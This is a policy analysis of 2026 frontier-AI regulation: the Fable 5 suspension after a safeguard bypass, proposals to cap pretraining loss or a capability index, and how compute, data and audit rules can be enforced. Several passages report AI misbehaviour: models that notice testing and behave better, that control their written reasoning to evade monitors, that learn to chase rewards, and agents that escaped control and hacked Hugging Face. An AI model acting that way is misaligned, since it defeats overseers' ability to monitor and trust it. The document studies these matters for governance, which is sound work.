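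Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, before officials had finished the benchmark. Both use the same underlying model. Fable was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to a few trusted organisations for defensive work.

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Lutnick's letter, which Reuters saw (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Dawn, 2026).

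The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around one of Fable's safeguards and used it to make the model identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called this a narrow bypass that exposed minor, known flaws. The company said that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new frontier model releases.

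Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models found the same flaws, and all eight models it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, blocking Fable did not deny China the ability described in the report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

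The government's fear was still reasonable. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. The public version had the same underlying abilities, and only its safeguards kept users from them. Once someone had got past one safeguard, officials could reasonably worry that other people would get past the rest. The two sides were partly talking about different things, since Anthropic measured what this bypass unlocked and officials worried about everything a better one might unlock.

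The public evidence favors Anthropic's case about the bypass, but Anthropic supplied most of that evidence, and the government published no technical findings. Some suspicion of the administration's motives is understandable, because it had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist earlier that year after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. However, OpenAI also limited the launch of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request, which suggests that the government had a wider concern about hacking.

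Lutnick allowed some US organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June and withdrew the controls on 30 June. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity and work with it on protocols for future models. Lutnick kept the right to bring back the licence requirement. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

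The order's legal basis was doubtful. The Commerce Department had previously held that using software remotely, without receiving its code, is not an export, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Anthropic complied and said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a transparent and fair process. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted extensive testing but said, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

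### Publishing the line

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners have begun drafting a common scale for bypasses. Anthropic's version scores how far a bypass takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the June bypass would score low on the first two.

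The scale would have given both sides a shared vocabulary, but it would not have settled when Lutnick should act, because the published outline has no score at which a government should intervene. The scale also has the base-case problem, because it compares each bypass with tools that are already available, so every powerful release would make the next bypass look less serious.

De Mooy wants the government to publish the abilities that trigger a review and keep the detailed tests secret. She points out that export rules for encryption long worked this way, with a public limit on key length and classified methods of assessment. The analogy is imperfect because an engineer chooses the length of a key, while an AI developer has to discover how well a model can hack. But a developer who knew that the threshold was, say, a 14-hour hacking task at a budget of 50 million tokens could test for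 it long before release.

The administration has not taken this advice. It finished its voluntary testing framework by the beginning of August and kept it confidential, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argued that officials had little to hide, because the science of testing is too young to certify any model as safe, and that some findings about hacking should stay private anyway. That is a good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to fail them, but not to conceal which abilities matter, because developers can't prepare for a threshold that nobody has described.

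## Could a law use a measure between inputs and capabilities?

Developers know a model's training compute well before they know how it performs on capability tests. Three measures fall between compute and tested capabilities: effective compute, pretraining loss, and an index that combines many test results into one score. In late 2026, leading scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly about using pretraining loss to limit AI development, and both companies published figures that AI developers normally keep secret.

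### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods. It is the amount of compute a developer would have needed to get the same result with the methods of some earlier year:

effective compute = training compute × m

Effective compute is a model's training compute multiplied by m, the gain in training efficiency since a base year. Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026, and training methods have become six times as efficient each year since 2024. Then m is 36, and the model's effective compute is 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP in 2024 terms. A law with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover this model if it measured effective compute, but not if it counted ordinary operations.

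This would keep the threshold from becoming outdated, provided that regulators could agree on m. If methods improved only threefold a year, m would be 9 and the same model's effective compute would be 4.5 × 10^26, a quarter of the earlier figure. Estimates such as Epoch AI's are industry averages, so a company could fairly dispute whether they apply to it.

A developer can estimate m before a large training run by training small models with the old and new methods. But Gundlach and colleagues found that some methods help large models much more than small ones, so estimates from small models may be wrong. The developer would also choose which old method to compare with, and a regulator could check the result only by learning some of the developer's most valuable secrets.

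A regulator could avoid some of these problems by working backwards from pretraining loss. Ten times more compute cuts the loss that training can still remove by about a third, according to the corrected Chinchilla equation. If a new method achieved the same reduction without extra compute, its m would be about 10. But a regulator with a reliable loss figure has little need to convert it into FLOP.

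### Pretraining loss

To measure pretraining loss, a developer gives the pretrained model text it has not seen and records the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next:

L = −(1/T) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)

T is the number of tokens and each p is one of those probabilities. OpenAI calls the result "log-perplexity". GPT-4's loss of about 0.91 on OpenAI's main test text means the model gave the correct token a probability of about 40% on average (a geometric mean). An unreleased OpenAI model from November 2026 has a loss of 0.732, which corresponds to an average probability of about 48%.

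A developer knows a model's final pretraining loss before reinforcement learning begins. Anything that helps the model predict text lowers this loss, whether it is more compute, cleaner data or a better design, so a regulator wouldn't need to know which of them a company had improved.

### A composite index

The Epoch Capabilities Index builds on Ho and colleagues' method for putting many benchmarks on one scale. It uses item response theory, a technique that examiners use to compare students who took different tests. In a simple form:

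expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(M − B)))

M is the model's ability, B is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and if a is 1, a model one unit better should score 73%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known results, so no model has to take every test. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains that Anthropic calculates its own version, which also includes internal benchmarks.

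The index reflects gains from reinforcement learning and reasoning, which pretraining loss misses, but nobody can calculate it until a model is ready to test. It is also imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of about 154, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4. If a law set its threshold at 155, Google and the regulator could both cite that estimate in their favour.

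A general index is also a poor measure of specialised dangers. The hypothetical virus model that SB 1047 would have missed would score very low, because it can't write software or answer exam questions. And a chatbot's score may rise because it got better at mathematics, even though it is no more useful to a terrorist.

### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. He argued that new abilities appear as loss falls, even when nobody has trained or thought to test for them. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at 0.91, could make good use of written reasoning. Models below 0.8 were powerful at hacking and mathematics, and one at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further major abilities between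 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

His other reasons are about how long the measure would stay useful. Developers replace benchmarks every few years because models become too capable for them, while OpenAI has tracked loss throughout. He also fears that AI systems will soon make a rush of discoveries about pretraining, perhaps as early as 2027, and that research on controlling those systems won't keep up. A limit on loss would apply however the discoveries came about.

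Pachocki proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would stop at each limit until they reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. His proposal included measures other than loss, although much of the later argument treated loss as the only one.

Pachocki's account of past models doesn't prove that a particular loss produces a particular ability. Mowshowitz pointed out that everything about AI models has been improving at once, so loss and mathematical skill would be correlated even if neither caused the other. Pachocki also says it wasn't clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. A legislature that set its threshold at a loss of 0.70 would therefore have little more evidence for its number than California had for 10^26.

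He also acknowledged that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, and that small improvements will mean more as models approach it. A fall from 0.76 to 0.73 is about a fifth of the possible improvement if the lowest loss is 0.60, but half if it is 0.70.

### METR's analysis

Two days later, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times faster. OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months at the new rate and about 17 months at the old one. How soon a limit at 0.70 could stop OpenAI's pretraining therefore depends heavily on which rate holds.

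The acceleration may be partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspected the curve's shape came from how OpenAI measured loss, and that others asked whether OpenAI had corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. Mowshowitz doubted Ord's explanation, though OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

METR also noticed that the Epoch index had not accelerated to the same degree, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. If the same fall in loss brings a large gain in capability one year and a smaller gain the next, legislators can't convert a loss limit into a level of danger.

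On 5 December METR suggested that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens, such as those spent on reasoning, which could explain the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and capability measures (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). METR called this a hypothesis in a note that had gone through less review than its usual reports. The hypothesis would fit OpenAI's progress from 2023 to 2025, which came mainly from reasoning and post-training.

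### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December with the loss curve for Claude. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agreed that AI must not improve itself without human oversight. He called loss an excellent research tool, and according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), he considers it a far better guide to capability than training compute. But he thought a limit should not be based on loss alone, mainly because loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning.

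The table gives the figures for his main examples, as 凤凰网 reports them. The index is Anthropic's own version.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The three Claude models had almost the same loss, but their scores rose by more than ten points. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with practically no change in loss. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A law that stopped models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

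Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A regulator could reasonably treat a very low loss as a sign that a model will be capable, but could not clear a model just because its loss was high.

Kaplan's examples are convincing, but they come from 2024 and 2025, when reasoning models were new. Anthropic's figures for the second half of 2026 look much better for Pachocki:

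| Claude model, 2026 | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model (August) | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model (September) | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model (November) | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Among these seven models, lower loss almost always goes with a higher score. The only exception is the August internal model, which scores less than two points below Opus 5.5. All seven came from one company within about six months, so they probably had similar post-training. Loss seems to rank models well when post-training stays the same and badly when it changes. A law has to work in both cases, because developers can change their post-training at any time.

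### How developers might respond to a limit

Kaplan next objected that developers could easily distort the measure. As 凤凰网 explains, a company could change how it reduces the learning rate at the end of pretraining, add training goals besides predicting the next token, or let the format of its training text drift from the test's. Any of these could raise the measured loss without weakening the product after reinforcement learning, and customers don't buy a model for its pretraining loss. Kaplan argued that a company, by contrast, could lower its index score only by making a worse product or lying about the results.

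He is right about loss, but he makes the index sound harder to manipulate than it is. A company could lower its index score by running official tests with a small token budget, which made models look weaker in AISI's experiments, while selling customers a larger one. An auditor could detect this more easily than a subtle change to pretraining, but only if the rules set the token budget for the tests.

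Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to give smaller models much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards. If an environment rewards the wrong behaviour, heavy training can teach the model to chase scores or ignore its instructions. Companies might also move ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning stage to escape the limit.

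Kaplan cited automated tests for misaligned behaviour, in which lower scores are better, as evidence that larger pretrained models are safer. Haiku 5.5, the smallest of four recent Claude models, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67. He called this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most likely to notice that it was being tested and might have behaved better as a result. The tests also compared different pretrained models rather than different amounts of reinforcement learning, so they don't directly show that more reinforcement learning is dangerous.

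Pachocki's concern about monitoring supports the opposite conclusion. A stronger pretrained model can do more reasoning without writing it down where people can check it. Kaplan accepted this, and noted that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. He replied that developers can strengthen the separate models that watch for misbehaviour too, as IT之家 reports. Stronger monitors may work for visible acts such as escaping a test environment, but they are less reassuring about plans that a model never writes down.

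This is a good reason to keep loss among the measures, even though o3 outperformed GPT-4.5. The index includes what a model achieves by reasoning at length in writing, which people can at least try to read. Loss may be a better warning of what a model can do without written reasoning. OpenAI found that models could complete more tasks this way as loss fell.

### Whose numbers, and whose interests

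Claude 3.5 Sonnet's loss of 0.279 and GPT-4o's of 0.904 don't show that Claude was better at predicting text, because the figures come from different test texts and use different units. Even on the same text, a model that divides it into longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions, so losses per token can't be compared directly.

Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggested correcting for this by measuring loss per byte of text. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.90 per token and its tokens average 4.5 bytes, while another has a loss of 0.80 and its tokens average 3.5 bytes. Dividing each loss by the average bytes per token and by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, gives 0.29 bits per byte for the first model and 0.33 for the second. The first model is therefore the better predictor, despite its higher loss per token.

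A fair comparison also needs a shared test text. OpenAI's test text comes from its own codebase, which favours models trained on a lot of similar code. Microsoft used that text with OpenAI's permission and reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, about the same as the pretrained model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison worked partly because both companies divide text into tokens in the same way. A regulator who wanted figures from every company would need a text that none of them had trained on, and would have to keep it secret.

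Each company has an interest in which measure the law adopts. A limit on loss alone would leave OpenAI free to pursue the reinforcement learning that produced o1 and o3, but given OpenAI's recent progress in pretraining, a limit at 0.70 would soon restrict it too. Anthropic would have an advantage under an index that it already calculates and understands, and Kaplan's argument for large pretrained models also favours its most expensive products. By its own figures, however, Anthropic would reach an index limit first. Its Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, though Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal setup and OpenAI's models only as they are available to the public.

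So neither proposal simply exempts the company that made it. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add an index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants outside evaluators working inside the companies and a waiting period before developers use a new frontier model for AI research. Pachocki had also asked for "other measurements," so the two disagree mostly about how much to rely on loss.

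A law could use the two measures for different purposes. Suppose that in 2025 a developer had to notify the regulator when a model's loss on OpenAI's text fell below 0.89, and take extra precautions if the model's index score passed 145. OpenAI would have had to report GPT-4.5 before post-training, but the model's score of 137 would not have triggered the extra precautions. OpenAI could have trained o3 without notifying the regulator, and the precautions would have applied only after someone tested the trained model and found that it scored 149.

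## Which of these rules can be enforced?

A regulator that has only a developer's word can't tell whether a new model took 9 × 10^24 operations to train, or whether it failed every test of virology. To enforce a rule, an agency has to know what evidence would reveal a breach, who holds it and what it costs to check. Companies will look for lawful ways around the rule, and its wording has to be clear enough for a judge to apply if the agency takes one of them to court.

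Compute rules do best on most of these points, but they are harder to apply than a single number suggests.

### Which operations count

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines probably give the most detailed official account of which compute to count. They include nearly all compute that adds to the finished model's capabilities, even compute used to generate synthetic text that the developer discards. California's SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original run, but it is less detailed about synthetic data and abandoned runs.

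The Commission leaves failed experiments out of the compute count, but it can be hard to say which runs failed. If a run goes wrong and the engineers restart it from a copy they saved a week earlier, the work up to that copy counts under the Commission's principle, but the lost week doesn't.

For a distilled model, the Commission does not count the compute used to train the parent model, but it does count the compute the parent uses to generate synthetic data for the new model. A merged model, by contrast, combines the parameters of several trained models. Each parent's training contributes directly to the result, so the same principle suggests adding together the compute used to train all of them, even though merging itself takes almost no computation.

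These choices can decide whether the EU's strictest rules apply. In a hypothetical example, a developer uses an older model with 200 billion parameters to generate 3 trillion tokens of training text, then keeps 1 trillion of them to train a new model with 50 billion parameters.

| Work | FLOP | Counts in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the new model on 24 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10^24 | Yes |
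| Writing the synthetic text | 1.2 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.5 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Other fine-tuning | 0.2 × 10^24 | Yes |
| An abandoned run | 0.9 × 10^24 | No |
| Evaluations | 0.1 × 10^24 | No |
| Training the older model | 12 × 10^24 | No |

The total is 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold of 10^25. If the developer counted only the synthetic text it kept, the total would be 9.3 × 10^24, below the threshold. Counting pretraining alone would give 7.2 × 10^24, and counting every row would give 2.3 × 10^25.

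The Commission also accepts any estimation method that the developer judges accurate to within 30%, so this developer could report 8 × 10^24 in good faith. An agency could address this by requiring a short report from every developer above 7 × 10^24 and keeping the full duties at 10^25.

The guidelines also use compute to determine who is responsible for a modified model. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. For an original that took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the cutoff is 4 × 10^24 FLOP. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model in the strictest class.

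This is easier to apply than SB 1047's combination of compute and cost, but it can miss a series of smaller modifications. If three companies modify a model in turn, each adding 30% to the compute of the version it received, total compute more than doubles without any of them becoming a provider. The Commission calls the one-third figure indicative, so it could presumably intervene.

### Gaps in the definitions

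In early 2025, before the guidelines appeared, Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos looked for techniques that could keep a capable model below the American and European thresholds. Their paper, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, discusses four and proposes a fix for each.

| Technique | Gap | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Biden's 2023 order did not make clear whether it counted | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute |
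| Distillation and other reuse of a trained model | Neither the order nor the AI Act dealt with a parent model below the threshold | Allow for a saving of up to about tenfold |
| Expansion, or adding parameters to a trained model | Both the original and the larger model could stay below the threshold | Allow for a saving of 20–76% |
| Extra compute for each answer | Neither law counted it | Allow for the training compute it replaces |

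Some evidence supports the 15% figure. Pistillo and Villalobos found that fine-tuning improves a language model's performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once the compute used for fine-tuning reaches 14.4% of the original compute. A legislature could write the 15% rule in one sentence. The Commission's approach of counting all fine-tuning is even simpler, and gives developers no reason to stop fine-tuning at 14% to stay under a threshold.

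Their other repairs would be difficult to enforce because they depend on how much compute a technique saved. Suppose a developer builds a model by expansion and uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP in total. If expansion saved 20%, training the model from scratch would have taken about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, but if it saved 76%, it would have taken 2.1 × 10^25. The EU threshold lies between the two, so the developer and the Commission could dispute the percentage for years.

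Compute used to generate answers is even harder to include. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more of it than usual can make up for about 100 times less training compute. But the developer doesn't know in advance how much its customers will use, and if it publishes the model's parameters, it will never find out.

For distillation, a better fix is to look at the parent model instead of estimating how much compute was saved. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn explain that New York's RAISE Act, as the governor signed it in December 2025, covers models distilled from a model above its compute and cost thresholds. This approach would defeat a trick that Harned describes in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, in which a company trains a parent model above 10^25 FLOP, never offers it in the EU, and sells Europeans only a smaller model that learned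 from it. Harned adds that the trick might fail anyway, because the AI Act also lets officials classify models by their capabilities.

To enforce a rule based on a model's parents, regulators would have to prove which models it was derived from. A company that distils its own model will have records of doing so, but one that secretly collects a competitor's outputs has every reason not to keep any. The law would also need to set a minimum amount of copying. Ordinary web pages now contain a lot of text written by AI, so without a minimum the rule might cover almost every new model trained on them.

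No method of counting training compute would cover one of Harned's examples. Researchers connected six openly available language models so that each could see the others' answers, and the group beat GPT-4o on a test of answer quality. Each model had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. The researchers hadn't trained or merged any models, so there was no new model whose training compute a regulator could check.

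### What chip records can confirm

The developer's own logs are the best evidence of training compute. A cloud provider can supply a second source because it knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long. If a customer rented 60,000 A100s for ten weeks, the chips would perform about 1.1 × 10^26 operations at full speed, or 4.5 × 10^25 at a more realistic 40% of that speed.

The records show the most computation a customer could have done on the rented chips, so they are more useful for showing that a company stayed below the threshold than that it crossed it. A customer who rented a twentieth as many chips for the same period could not have reached 10^25 operations on them. A customer who rented all 60,000 might have trained one large model or ten small ones, or spent half the time answering users' questions. The provider usually can't tell which without looking at the customer's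 work.

A developer can also divide a training run between several providers. Harned noted early progress in training models across distant sites, which could weaken rules that apply to a single large cluster. Some of the biggest developers own their data centres, so the company under investigation also keeps the chip records. An inspector would then have to compare the chips on site with the company's logs and with the total compute implied by the model's size and training tokens. This takes a few engineers and accountants, and is probably still the cheapest check for any of these rules.

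### Auditing a dataset

A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 90,000 years to read the text Meta used to train Llama 3.1. Auditors therefore have to search or sample, and random samples rarely include a few dangerous documents among billions. Searching works well for a known web address or an exact sentence, but less well for the same idea in different words. Synthetic data makes searching harder, because a model can restate a forbidden paper's contents in text that has no link to the paper.

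Most datasets are also secret. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026), an article supporting AB 2013, reports that researchers found child sexual abuse material in a widely used image dataset only because outsiders could inspect it. Even a court may struggle to get a full account of the training data. In a copyright case, Meta listed just nine magazine issues, from a 17-year period, as training material. The judge said this seemed "rather fanciful", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

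A membership inference test checks whether a model predicts a particular text unusually well, which would suggest that the text was in its training data. Duan and colleagues tried such tests in 2024 on language models whose training data was public, and in most cases the tests did barely better than guessing. Developers usually train large models on each document only once or a few times, so most documents leave little trace. Texts that a model has memorised, often because they appeared many times in the training data, are easier to detect.

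In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a more promising method called proof of training data. The developer saves copies of the model during training and records which data it used between one copy and the next. An auditor then repeats some of these segments of training and checks that the results match the saved copies. The auditor also tests whether each copy is unusually good at predicting the data that the developer says it was just trained on. The method caught every cheating strategy known from earlier research.

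But it needs the developer's full cooperation from the first day of training, and the experiments used small models. Retraining is also expensive, so an auditor would check only a sample. If a developer hid forbidden data in one segment and the auditor retrained 1% of the segments, the auditor would have a 1% chance of retraining that segment.

A law on training data is easiest to enforce when it requires a company to publish a document, such as a summary of the data, because anyone can see if the document is missing. It's much harder to show that a published summary is false or incomplete.

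### The challenge to AB 2013

xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, sued California to block AB 2013's requirement to publish a summary of training data. On 4 March 2026 Jesus Bernal, a federal judge, refused to suspend the law while the case continues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, quotes his reasoning at length.

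Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech, which American courts protect less strongly than political speech, so the state has to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and does not go further than necessary. Bernal thought customers could plausibly use the information, for instance to check whether a model had learned from medical data. But he also wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of eventually winning on this point.

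xAI's complaint about vague wording did worse. Bernal accepted that "high-level summary" was not very clear on its own, but twelve specific topics follow it in the statute. xAI objected that the law doesn't define "dataset", and he observed that the company had used the word without difficulty throughout its own complaint.

The company also argued that the law would expose trade secrets and take its property without compensation. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* reports that Bernal found the trade secret claim too general, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries. The property claim may be stronger for older systems, because their developers chose the data before the law existed.

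xAI appealed, and three judges of the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. They seemed sceptical of xAI's position and mentioned recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, as reported by Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

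A win for California would not settle whether a state may ban particular data. Bernal stressed that nothing in AB 2013 suggested a plan to censor models because of what they had learned. A law that ordered developers to remove virology papers would have that purpose, so California would need a different defence, probably one based on public safety.

Victory would not make the summaries accurate either. AB 2013 has no enforcement clause, so the Attorney General must enforce it through the state's general unfair competition law and decide which companies are worth pursuing.

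### Who tests the testers

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities need more access than a customer has. They may have to test a model before its release and without its safeguards, which can be very expensive. They also need unusual skills. A thorough evaluation might require experts in fields such as cybersecurity, mental health, privacy and physical safety, according to guidelines for policymakers cited in Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* (2026).

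Governments employ few people who can evaluate frontier models. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, evaluate every frontier model before release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that under this plan CAISI could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If CAISI had enough staff to test only three models in a season and companies finished six, three could be released without a completed test.

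Private evaluators could fill the gap, but at present the companies they examine usually hire them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic member of the California Assembly, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs, CalMatters reports. Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted.

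California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. Under AB 1405, anyone who audits an AI system for compliance with state law must register from 2029. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the same matter at the audited company within the past year. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of "independent verification organizations", which must show the state that they are competent to assess AI risks. Neither law requires developers to be audited, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

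SB 813 gives companies another reason to get an audit. If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. This could encourage careful companies to get audited, but it could also reward a company for finding a lenient auditor, because the two laws let developers choose their auditors.

In November, an expert panel appointed by Newsom recommended going further by making independent testing compulsory, letting the state revoke auditors' licences, and considering whether officials should assign evaluations to auditors. Assignment would address the conflict of interest more directly than registration does, since an auditor who criticised one company would not lose the next contract. To pay for the audits, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists suggests a common fund from companies and governments,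 an idea Anthropic has endorsed. Khan thinks that with only about five frontier laboratories, a government team might be faster and more independent than a new private industry.

Newsom also asked the panel to consider placing verifiers inside frontier companies. An embedded evaluator could follow a training run, read incident logs and examine models that the company never releases, all of which a yearly audit might miss. METR did roughly this at Anthropic, but the company's redactions kept the best evidence from outsiders. A law on embedded evaluators would therefore have to let them give their full findings to a regulator, even if the company limits what they can publish.

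Courts would have more trouble with capability rules than with a list of twelve topics. Khan notes that OpenAI's plan relies on the term "severe risk" without defining it. She also recalls that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and that four years later officials still hadn't settled which incidents were reportable. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn argue that any test with several qualitative parts would create too much uncertainty. That seems too strong, because judges routinely apply broad standards such as reasonable care. But a company facing a fine will find it much easier to dispute whether its model provides "significant uplift" than how many operations were used to train it.

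### The first year of SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on developers to describe their own safety practices and then follow them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the law trusts companies to design precautions and publish evidence because they know most about the risks, while government bodies check their claims. Ziosi and colleagues consider the law a critical first step, but say California must strengthen independent evaluation and make sure officials learn enough about serious incidents.

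The experts who could do this checking are in demand. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the state office that receives incident reports, and an adviser now works at OpenAI.

Verification was the weakest part of SB 53 from the start. The law has no systematic way to check compliance and depends on press reports, tips from staff and the Attorney General's suspicions, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). It omits the compulsory audits in SB 1047. Late amendments also left fewer employees protected if they report a danger, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). Newsom's panel has since proposed extending that protection to contractors and former staff.

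Developers must report a critical incident within 15 days of discovering it, but the state began the year without an official reporting system, and the law doesn't define "discover", according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A company could argue that it discovered an incident when its engineers finished investigating it, rather than when an alarm went off.

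A promise that a company wrote itself is hard to enforce, as an early accusation under SB 53 showed. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its own safety framework required. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only for models that combined strong hacking ability with the ability to work alone for long periods. Under SB 53 a vague promise is therefore safer for a company than a precise one, unless the state sets a minimum level of detail.

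The biggest test was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which the state considered below SB 53's reporting threshold. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November, but for public nuisance and unfair competition, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the complaint says OpenAI answered subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts", other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI replies that it has published a detailed technical report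 and an independent one, and that Bonta has singled it out over a problem every major laboratory has found. No court has tested the allegations yet.

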